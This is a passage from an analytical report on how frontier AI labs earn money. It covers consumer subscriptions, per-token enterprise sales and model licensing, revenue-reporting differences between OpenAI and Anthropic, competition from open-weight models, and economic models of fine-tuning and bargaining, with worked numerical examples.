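| Cost of winning a sale | Low per subscriber, plus app-store fees | Sales staff, discounts and cloud providers' fees | High, because engineers may have to study the customer's data first |
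| Contract length | Usually a month | Often no commitment, sometimes several years | Usually a year or more |
| Cancellation | Before the next payment | The customer can simply send fewer requests | At renewal, when the customer may lose the model |
| Dependence on a few customers | Very low | Can be high | Usually high |
| When use doubles | Costs rise but subscriptions don't | Token revenue and costs both rise | Nothing changes for the lab, unless the licence is metered |

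### Subscribers, free users and advertising

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million of them paid. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, compares this with February, when ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million individual subscribers. The share of users who paid rose from about 5.6% to 8.3%. Some of that increase may come from a broader count, because the December figure could include employees whose companies pay for their access. OpenAI had more than 9 million such users in February.

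A small change in the paying share can decide whether a chatbot covers its computing costs. Suppose it has 100 users. Five pay $20 a month and cost $8 each to serve, and the other 95 pay nothing and cost $0.50 each:

amount left = (5 × $20) − (5 × $8) − (95 × $0.50) = $12.50

A free user costs a sixteenth as much as a subscriber, but free users together account for more than half of the computing bill. If s is the share of users who pay, the average amount left per user is 12s − 0.5(1 − s), or 12.5s − 0.5. This reaches zero when 4% of users pay.

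| Change to the example | Left each month from 100 users |
|---|---|
| No change | $12.50 |
| Three users pay instead of five | −$12.50 |
| Eight users pay instead of five | $50.00 |
| Each free user costs $0.75 | −$11.25 |
| Each subscriber costs $12 | −$7.50 |
| An app store keeps 15% of every subscription | −$2.50 |
| Adverts bring in $0.25 from each free user | $36.25 |

These costs are invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per user, so we can't tell from outside whether ChatGPT's subscriptions cover the cost of its free use. With about 1.1 billion free users, even a ten-cent difference in the monthly cost of serving each one comes to $1.3 billion a year.

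OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. In the example, a free user who brings in more than $0.50 a month from adverts becomes profitable without subscribing. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024 and had roughly 3.3 billion daily users, or about $4 a month for each user. ChatGPT would need only a fraction of that, but Meta has spent two decades building its advertising business, and generating a long answer costs more than showing someone a friend's photo. Adverts also have an advantage over subscriptions because people who use the chatbot more see more adverts.

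OpenAI may be losing interest in free users for their own sake. It reportedly wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Consumers no longer provide most of OpenAI's revenue. They accounted for about 60% of it at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected businesses to catch up only at the end of the year. But in August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses had overtaken consumers, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. In July alone, consumer revenue grew by 20% and enterprise revenue by 32%. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses still provided more than half of revenue, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

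OpenAI ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. If consumers provided just under half of that, they paid at most about $2.1 billion a month. That is no more than $21 a month for each of the 100 million paying users in December, or $1.74 for each weekly user.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports a company-wide adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion, but costs grew by about $4.1 billion. These costs include training new models for every kind of customer, so free chatbot users are not responsible for the whole loss.

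### Charging by the token

Anthropic has far fewer consumer users than OpenAI. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Yet Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than OpenAI's $10 billion, although the two companies count some sales differently.

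In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that $13.1 billion, or about 80%, came from businesses that pay according to use. Consumers contributed at most the remaining $3.2 billion, some of which may have come from businesses that pay by the seat.

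According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens over those six months. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about 88 cents a year earlier on the same figures. At 15 cents, the lab keeps $850 after computing costs when a business buys $1,000 of tokens, and $1,700 if the business doubles its use. In the consumer example, a subscriber who doubles their use costs the lab $16 instead of $8, so it keeps $4 instead of $12. The lab also keeps less as use grows when a business pays a flat price per seat.

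Anthropic also has to pay for research and training out of what its customers leave. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, compares revenue with all of the company's computing costs. Anthropic earned about 67 cents for every dollar of computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. (Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion for the first half, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure. Tully's figure for the second quarter, $5.6 billion, fits the lower total better.)

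Token revenue is exposed to price cuts, unlike a fixed licence fee. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's amended figures, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

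A few customers provide much of Anthropic's revenue. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers provided around a fifth of it in the first half of the year. Each paid about $270 million a month on average, as much as 14 million people paying $20 a month. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

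Anthropic also has many large customers besides its top two. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, up from 950 a year earlier. Of these, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. Losing a typical customer in this group would hardly affect Anthropic, unlike losing one of the top two.

### Licensing a model that the customer runs

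Suppose a lab charges $1 million a year for a licence to run a customised model on the customer's machines, and spends $200,000 on support. It keeps $800,000 whether the customer uses the model all day or hardly at all. If the lab instead ran the model itself, charged an average of $8 per million tokens and spent 15% of that on computing, it would keep $6.80 per million tokens.

The licence would then earn the lab more as long as the customer used less than about 118 billion tokens a year. An agent that uses 3 million tokens per task would reach that total after about 39,000 tasks, ignoring discounts for repeated text. A fixed licence is a poor deal for a lab whose customer is about to use agents across the company. It is a better deal for a lab that is short of chips, because the lab can take on the customer without finding more computing power.

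A metered licence lets the lab earn more as the customer's use grows. The contract might allow 100 billion tokens a year and charge $2 for each million above that. If the customer used 200 billion, the lab would earn another $200,000 at almost no cost. But the lab can't see what happens on an air-gapped machine, so it has to rely on software that counts the tokens or, like Mistral, on customers' reports and audits.

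Customising a model also brings in money, but much of it goes to engineers' salaries and the fee may not recur. Signing up another consumer chatbot subscriber, by contrast, takes almost no staff time, but running the model costs money every month.

Nobody outside the labs can reliably estimate their customisation revenue. Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed account of a frontier lab's finances so far, and the breakdown journalists have reported from it separates usage fees from subscriptions. OpenAI has told shareholders how its revenue is split between consumers and businesses, but neither breakdown lists fine-tuning separately.

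Anthropic probably earns almost nothing from customisation, because the only model its customers can fine-tune is a small one from 2024. OpenAI's income from it is harder to guess, since it has charged at least $10 million for custom projects. A hundred projects a year at $10 million each would bring in $1 billion, about as much as OpenAI earned every nine days in the third quarter, though not all of that would be for fine-tuning.

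### Why the labs' revenue figures are hard to compare

Labs usually announce annualised revenue, which for a fast-growing company can be far above its actual sales for the year. 董 summarises a Bloomberg report on this gap in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* ("The numbers game behind trillion-dollar valuations"). Anthropic had sales of about $4.6 billion in 2025, when it was announcing an annualised figure of more than $9 billion. OpenAI expected sales of about $35 billion in 2026, half the $70 billion in annualised revenue it hoped to reach by the end of the year.

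OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of September implies about $4.2 billion for that month, compared with a monthly average of $3.3 billion for the quarter. Revenue for the first three quarters comes to about $22.4 billion. Three more months at September's level would add $12.5 billion, so OpenAI could earn its $35 billion for the year without growing further.

One good month can also raise an annualised figure sharply. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, but the company soon reported an annualised figure of $81 billion, after a one-month surge that *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) calls startling. In the same filing, the company warned investors that growth might slow sharply. Companies can also annualise a quarter or use the value of signed contracts, so two annualised figures from the same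 date may measure different things.

Sales through cloud providers add another difficulty. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, point out. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $20, and the lab has $60 of other costs:

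| | Counting the full sale | Counting only the lab's share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Fee to the cloud provider | $20 | Already deducted |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 25% |

The lab makes the same profit either way, but Anthropic's method gives it higher revenue and a lower margin. The difference could be large, because Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

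This probably explains much of the confusion over OpenAI's revenue. News reports in September put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) then put it at $50 billion, and sources said the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same adjustment applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would become about $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion.

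That is only a rough estimate. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures decided they lacked the information to do it accurately. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable if a company applies it consistently. He was more critical of the attention to annualised revenue, which he compared to studying a kindergarten pupil's report card.

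The labels "consumer" and "enterprise" don't solve the problem either. A freelance programmer may use a personal subscription entirely for work, and a company may buy tokens to run a chatbot for consumers.

### Flexible customers and fixed computing bills

Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing than its customers have promised to buy. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that, by early November 2026, the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) adds that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September and that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030.

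Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services by the end of June, equal to about 12 weeks of revenue at the second quarter's rate of sales. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Even when a business has committed to spend a set amount, the timing of Anthropic's revenue depends partly on how much the business uses.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments relates to deals that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Its contract with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, at $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Tully calculated from the original prospectus that 70% of the main computing deals, by value, could not be cancelled, and Anthropic has since added more.

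Shorter contracts reduce this risk but cost more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said was significantly more expensive than computing under its multi-year deals. This spending and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Excluding that charge and the cost of employees' shares, its adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

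Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such a contract gives Anthropic some of the security of a licence while still letting it earn more as usage grows. The customer takes on the risk that prices will fall or that another lab will release a better model, so the discount has to be large enough to compensate.

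A sudden drop in demand wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic immediately. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, twice what it owed for computing over the next year. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A longer slump would be much more dangerous, because its computing commitments continue for years.

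OpenAI has the same problem and less revenue. In September, Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, put its computing commitments at $750 billion. Consumer subscriptions offer little protection, since most subscribers can cancel in any month.

A lab that licenses models to run on customers' own machines avoids part of this risk, because the customer bears the cost of any idle chips. The lab still needs computing power to train its models, but it doesn't have to guess years in advance how many tokens its customers will want.

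### Is enterprise revenue stickier?

People in the software industry often assume that businesses are more loyal than consumers, because changing a system that employees rely on takes time and money. Anthropic's figures appear to support this. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This measure normally takes the customers a company had a year ago and compares what they spend now with what they spent then:

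net revenue retention = their spending now ÷ their spending a year ago

A figure of 900% means that customers who spent $1 a year ago now spend $9 on average. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 12-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If both figures cover the same revenue and period, customers it already had a year earlier provided nearly three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue.

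But net revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave. Suppose a lab had ten customers who each spent $1. Five leave, and the other five increase their spending to $18 each. Total spending rises from $10 to $90, so net revenue retention is 900%, even though half of the customers have gone. Gross revenue retention, which ignores any increase in a customer's spending, is a better test of loyalty and would be 50% in this example. The 900% figure mostly reflects how quickly businesses adopted coding tools and agents during an exceptional year.

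There isn't an equivalent figure for consumers. ChatGPT's paying users roughly doubled in ten months, from 50 million to 100 million, but that growth doesn't reveal how many cancelled. OpenAI might have signed up about 7 million subscribers a month and lost 3% of its existing ones, or signed up 12.5 million and lost 10%. A subscriber who brings in $12 a month after computing costs is worth $400 over an average stay if 3% cancel each month, but only $120 if 10% do.

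Recent changes in enterprise revenue suggest that businesses respond quickly to better models and lower prices. OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, and Brockman described the first half of the year as difficult. Growth jumped to almost 50% in the third quarter. Dina, citing Bloomberg, attributes the jump to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credits demand for OpenAI's enterprise products.

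Over the same three months, Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47%. Cape Fear Advisors note that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. To explain the slowdown, Mowshowitz mentions both Anthropic's less competitive models and claims that demand is seasonally weaker in the third quarter. The slowdown suggests that a business can easily send its next project to another lab, though it isn't evidence that customers left, because Anthropic's revenue still grew. The surge in October suggests that businesses can come back just as easily.

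Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from customers it may not want to keep. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from use that broke its terms. Some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If Anthropic got better at stopping this, it could lose around $2 billion of revenue over a similar period.

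A company with a working system may still decide that changing suppliers to save a small part of its Anthropic bill isn't worth the trouble. About half of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, but that spending made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Such reluctance would protect Anthropic's existing income better than its contracts do, at least until the bills grow large enough for finance departments to examine closely.

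The published figures support the claim that a business that likes a model can increase its spending many times over, which a person on a $20 subscription can't do. The common claim that businesses are also less likely to leave is still unproven.

Customisation should produce the most loyal customers, because a company that has spent months preparing data and tests with one supplier has more to lose by switching. Mistral and Cohere don't publish the retention figures needed to test this. OpenAI's inactive fine-tuning customers are a reason for doubt, but they had mostly paid for small training jobs. An organisation that has paid millions for its own model would probably be more reluctant to abandon it.

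## What does this demand do to the competitive position of the frontier labs?

On the platforms that publish data, open-weight models now handle much of the cheap, high-volume work, but customers still spend most of their money on closed models. A company that could run its own model can bargain for a lower price even if it never switches. Fine-tuning strengthens the company's bargaining position if it makes a cheaper model good enough for the job. This pressure on the frontier labs depends on a steady supply of good open-weight models, and the best of these now come from China.

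### How much work has moved to open-weight models

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, sells access to hundreds of AI models through a single gateway and publishes monthly figures on their use. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14% of estimated spending. From these figures, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that closed models cost on average about 7.8 times as much per token as open-weight models. The last column of the table below gives the same ratio for earlier months.

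| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | More than 9 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In December 2025 the open-weight share of tokens was below 10%, close to the 11% of workloads that Menlo's survey found at about the same time. By October 2026 that share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

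Open-weight models' share of total spending more than doubled in July, when developers started paying for better ones. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* attributes more than 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Traffic to Moonshot's Kimi models more than quadrupled, with nearly all of the increase going to the new Kimi K3. The older Kimi models lost little traffic, so most of K3's traffic was either new or came from other companies' models.

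*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. The shift from 36% to 56% open-weight tokens would have lowered the average by about 24% even if both kinds of token had stayed at their July prices, so the fall doesn't mean that the closed labs cut their prices. The same figures imply that the average closed token became about 5% more expensive, probably because the cheaper jobs had moved elsewhere.

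Closed models may still have lost revenue on the gateway that month. At these prices and shares, spending on them fell unless total token volume grew by more than about 38%. It had grown by 29% in June.

Vercel's figures cover only apps that send requests through its gateway. They leave out ChatGPT subscribers, companies that buy directly from a lab or through another cloud provider, and models that companies run on their own machines. A gateway also attracts developers who like to switch between models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average.

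A few heavy users can also change the token share quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, although such models already processed 29% of all tokens. In August, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, described enterprise adoption as still early.

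The pattern is similar on the marketplace OpenRouter. Open-weight models reached 69.1% of tokens from named models there in one week of 2026, according to venture capitalist Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026). Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sevenfold between March and August, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

But OpenRouter is small compared with the frontier labs. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue was $140 million in July, from a fee of about 5% on what customers spend, so they were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year. That is about 4% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and some of it goes to Anthropic.

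Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on three companies that host open-weight models (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI) because the large cloud providers don't appear to report how much of their business comes from such models.

These figures are evidence about cheap standard models and don't measure fine-tuning. A developer who sends a request to DeepSeek through Vercel normally uses the same model as everyone else, so the host earns standard enterprise revenue. A company that runs a tuned model on its own chips, as C3 AI's customers might, doesn't appear in the gateway figures. The figures still matter for customisation because a company could fine-tune any of those standard models to make its own.

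### The most a lab can charge

A customer that could run its own model has an alternative, which limits the price a lab can charge. Suppose the customer uses T tokens a year and would get value V from its own model. Running that model costs F a year plus c per token. The lab's model is worth an extra G a year to the customer and costs p per token. The customer does at least as well with the lab if:

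V + G − pT ≥ V − F − cT

V cancels out, and the highest price the customer will accept is:

p = c + F/T + G/T

Suppose c is $0.70 per million tokens, including the cost of renting chips, since a customer with more work needs more of them. F is $2 million for engineers and upkeep, and G is $3 million. At 1 trillion tokens a year, the ceiling is $0.70 + $2.00 + $3.00 = $5.70 per million tokens. At 10 trillion, with G unchanged, the ceiling falls to $0.70 + $0.20 + $0.30 = $1.20.

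A lab can charge more than the cost of self-hosting if its model is better, and how much more depends on whether the benefit grows with use. The break-even volume doesn't account for this because it treats the lab's model and the self-hosted one as equally useful.

| Extra value of the lab's model | Ceiling at 1 trillion tokens | Ceiling at 10 trillion tokens | Most the customer would pay a year for 10 trillion |
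|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.70 | $0.90 | $9 million |
| $3 million, however much the customer uses | $5.70 | $1.20 | $12 million |
| Grows with the square root of use | $5.70 | $1.85 | $18.5 million |
| Grows in proportion to use | $5.70 | $3.90 | $39 million |

G might stay fixed as use grows if the better model matters for only one yearly decision, such as how an insurer sets its prices. It might grow in proportion to use if the model resolves more customer complaints without human help, since each extra complaint resolved brings the same benefit. Many companies are probably somewhere in between, because they use AI first where it is most valuable and then extend it to routine work.

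If G stays fixed, a huge customer may be worth little more to the lab than a large one. Suppose the lab spends $0.60 per million tokens on computing. At the ceiling price, it makes a profit of $5.1 million from the customer with 1 trillion tokens and $6 million, only 18% more, from the one with 10 trillion.

Fine-tuning raises F and can lower G. If the customer spends $1 million a year on training and this cuts the lab's advantage from $3 million to $0.5 million, the ceiling at 1 trillion tokens falls from $5.70 to $4.20. If the training cuts the advantage only to $2.5 million, the ceiling rises to $6.20, and the customer would have done better not to train the model. If the tuned model does the job better than the lab's, G is negative, and the lab has to charge less than the customer's own costs to keep the work.

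A small customer can't credibly threaten to run its own model, because at 100 billion tokens a year, self-hosting in this example would cost $20.70 per million tokens. It can still rent Kimi K3 from a provider for about $6 per million on the mix of tokens used earlier, so that price replaces c + F/T in the formula. Other closed models can also set the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs about $4 per million on the same mix, so for some work, competition from OpenAI limits another frontier lab's price more than its customers' ability to run their own models does.

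### Have open-weight models held prices down?

Many customers benefit from open-weight competition without switching providers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese providers since early 2025, even for users who didn't switch. Buyers can also quote the public price of a usable alternative when they negotiate.

The history of token prices fits this explanation. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A statistical test dates a change in the trend to May 2024, the month DeepSeek released its V2 model at prices far below those of models like GPT-4. Du interprets this as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. But the test can't show why the trend changed, and by Du's own measure of productivity, most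 of the gains in 2024 came from better technology. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also have lowered prices without DeepSeek.

Open-weight models aren't always much cheaper than proprietary ones. In July 2026, Tunguz (2026) compared prices for work with nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

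Labs can also make it harder for customers to leave. An agent may depend on one lab's tool-calling format and on stored memories from earlier work, which another provider's model may not be able to use without extra programming. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that these switching costs can grow even as token prices fall. In the formula, a one-off migration cost has the same effect as a higher F. For a customer using 1 trillion tokens a year, a $1 million migration spread over two years would raise the ceiling by $0.50 per million tokens. Some companies pay to build software for switching between suppliers to avoid this lock-in.

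### Who gets the most valuable work

The frontier labs may not mind losing cheap tokens if they keep the work customers pay most for. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic were heavily used, while models such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen handled large amounts of cheaper work. Across all models, price had little relationship with use. The study concludes that closed labs still have pricing power for critical work.

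That conclusion may be right, but a flat relationship between price and use is weak evidence for it. More expensive models are usually better, so the comparison mixes the effects of price and quality. A stronger test would track how customers respond when one model's price changes. The study also predates Kimi K3, and the division can shift quickly. In the Vercel figures, open-weight models' share of spending rose from under 4% to 14% in two months.

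Even so, 86% of spending in August went to closed models, on a platform where switching is unusually easy. The labs' position looks secure for work where a mistake is expensive, such as changing a bank's payment software. It is less secure for work that an open-weight model can do adequately, and that category grows with each release. A lab therefore has to keep producing better models to retain its most valuable customers, and producing them is the most expensive part of its business.

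### A model of pricing

Economists have started to model which customers should fine-tune and how a lab should charge them. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, assume a single seller. A customer's benefit from a task is:

w × xᵅ × yᵝ × (b + z)ᵞ

Here w is the value of doing the task accurately, b is the quality of the model before fine-tuning, and x, y and z are the numbers of input, output and fine-tuning tokens. The exponents α, β and γ add up to less than one, so each extra token helps less than the one before.

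The customer pays for training once, but fine-tuning helps with every task, so its benefit grows with the number of tasks. Input and output tokens help only with the task they are used for. Under these assumptions, a single number, θ, summarises how many tasks a customer has and how valuable they are, and the customer should fine-tune if θ is above a threshold. The threshold rises as standard models improve, so fewer customers should fine-tune. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for closing its fine-tuning service.

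In the paper's worked example, each exponent is a quarter, each kind of token costs the seller an eighth of a unit to process, and b is 1. Customers vary in both the value and the number of their tasks. If the seller priced at cost, the 25% of customers with θ above 0.5 would fine-tune. A monopolist that can't observe θ charges more and sells fine-tuning only to the 11% with θ above about 0.67. Another 33% buy the standard model and 56% buy nothing. If b doubles, only about 7% fine-tune under the monopolist. A lab's pricing can therefore make demand for fine-tuning look smaller than it would be at cost, though these percentages follow from invented numbers and are not forecasts.

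The seller can maximise its profit by offering a menu of contracts, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Each contract applies the same percentage markup to the cost of input, output and fine-tuning tokens. In the example, a customer with θ of 0.5 pays twice the cost per token, and one with θ of 0.67 pays a third more than the cost. The largest customer pays no markup but a much bigger upfront fee. The paper's abstract mentions higher markups for heavier users, but the calculation gives lower ones. Anthropic's discounts for businesses that commit to a minimum spend are similar.

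A monopoly is a poor description of the present market. In slides for a later talk with the same title, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add a group of open-weight providers that sell tokens at cost. Customers with a low θ use only the open-weight models. Those in the middle buy from the closed lab, which has to sell them just enough extra tokens that they don't want to add open-weight ones. The lab can treat the customers with the highest θ much as a monopolist would. This matches the idea that closed labs keep the most valuable work.

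However, the main result assumes that fine-tuning improves the closed lab's model but not the open-weight ones. The market in late 2026 looks more like the reverse, since customers can fine-tune most open-weight models but not the frontier labs' best ones. If fine-tuning worked better on open-weight models, the lab could lose some of its most valuable customers to them instead of its least valuable ones. Cursor and Thomson Reuters have started to make roughly this switch for part of their work.

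### A model of bargaining

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, look at a lab and a specialist company that share the revenue from a product, such as a legal assistant. They first agree on the lab's share, δ. The lab then builds a general model with performance a, and the specialist improves it by an amount e. Revenue equals the final performance, a + e. In the version with the simplest costs, the two earn:

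lab's profit = δ(a + e) − c₀a²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)(a + e) − c₁e²

Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each improvement costs more than the last. The specialist moves second and stops when a little more improvement would cost as much as it brings in, which gives e = (1 − δ)/(2c₁). By the same reasoning, the lab chooses a = δ/(2c₀). A higher share for the lab leads to a better general model and less fine-tuning.

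Even a lab that could dictate the terms would sometimes earn more by leaving the specialist a share of the revenue. Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, so the specialist can improve the product more cheaply than the lab, and count revenue in units of $100 million. If the lab takes all the revenue, the specialist does no fine-tuning, the product earns $50 million and the lab makes a profit of $25 million. If the lab takes two-thirds, the product earns $67 million and the lab's profit rises to $33 million. If the lab could improve the product more cheaply than the specialist, it would do best to take everything. Laufer and colleagues compare the revenue-sharing arrangement to Apple's practice of letting outside developers sell iPhone apps and taking a share.

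The paper also considers two criteria for a good division of the revenue. In this example, the two sides would earn equal profits if the lab took about 42% of the revenue, while their combined profit would be highest if it took a third. Both sides contribute to the product under either division.

The example assumes that the specialist earns nothing if it can't agree with the lab, which is its main weakness here. This was nearly true for some companies in 2023, but a specialist can now fine-tune an open-weight model instead. The table extends the example to include such an alternative, with the lab choosing the best deal it can still get.

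| Specialist's profit without the lab | Lab's share of revenue | Total revenue | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | $67 million | $33 million | $17 million |
| $25 million | 50% | $75 million | $31 million | $25 million |
| $40 million | 20% | $90 million | $17 million | $40 million |

A modest alternative hardly hurts the lab, because the specialist gets a larger share and improves the product in response, but a strong alternative halves the lab's profit. The lab also spends less on the general model as its own share falls, though a real frontier lab has many customers and wouldn't cut its research over one contract.

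When there are several specialists, some pay to improve the model, as Thomson Reuters did. Others sell it unchanged, which in practice makes them buyers of the standard model. The rest stay out because their share of the revenue wouldn't cover the cost of entering the market. A company such as a chip designer with a private language might also find the model worthless unchanged but profitable after enough training.

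Frontier labs rarely ask for a share of a customer's revenue, but because they charge by the token, they also earn more when the customer's product succeeds. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 comes closer to the paper's arrangement because it requires large resellers to negotiate a separate agreement.

### Customers as rivals

A company that builds a successful product on a lab's model can learn how to replace that model. Cursor sold access to other companies' models before it trained its own, and its Composer 2.5 now competes with the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Harvey has done something similar in law.

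Companies that build products on the labs' models have an important advantage in data. Cursor can see which suggestions programmers accept and which they delete, and a legal software company can see how lawyers edit a draft. The lab may process the same requests, but to reassure business customers it often promises not to train on their data. Labs usually forbid customers to train competing models on the labs' outputs, but this doesn't prevent a company from training on its users' own edits.

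A lab could lose a lot of revenue if one large customer switched to its own model. Anthropic's two largest customers each paid it about $270 million a month. If one of them moved half of its work to its own model, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion a year, or more than 2% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. It might also have to offer the other customer a better price.

So far, though, Thomson Reuters and Cursor have remained customers of the labs. A specialist's own model usually takes over the frequent, predictable tasks first, while the hard ones still go to the frontier labs' models. If the specialist's product becomes cheaper to run and attracts more users, the labs could even sell the specialist more tokens than before.

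A lab can also threaten to launch its own product in the customer's field. In the bargaining example, a lab that could earn $20 million from its own legal assistant would refuse the deal in the last row of the table, which gives it only $17 million, and compete instead. But the more often labs do this, the more reason their other customers have to prepare an alternative. A lab that wants to sell to every law firm and bank therefore has to weigh the profit from a new product against the risk of losing its customers' trust.

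### Why a lab might leave specialisation to others

Frontier labs are good at spreading the cost of one model over millions of users. Improving that model benefits every customer as soon as the lab releases it, whereas customising a model for a bank helps only that bank. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn, so a general improvement that raised revenue by 1% would bring in $500 million a year, the same as 50 custom projects at $10 million each.

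Specialised work also needs the same engineers and chips as the general model. A lab that fell behind its rivals by spending too much time on individual customers could lose far more standard enterprise revenue than it gained from customisation. On this view, a lab can reasonably let Fireworks, Mistral and Amazon do the tuning.

The drawback is that those companies then have the closest relationship with the customer. They also get more practice at replacing frontier models with every project. Fireworks has now helped Harvey and Cursor do this for some tasks.

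Labs help prevent this by sending engineers to work at customers' offices, which keeps the lab close to the customer while it still sells tokens from one shared model. Google's tuning of its smaller models is another compromise, and it suggests that labs serve one model to everyone partly by choice.

### Where the starting models come from

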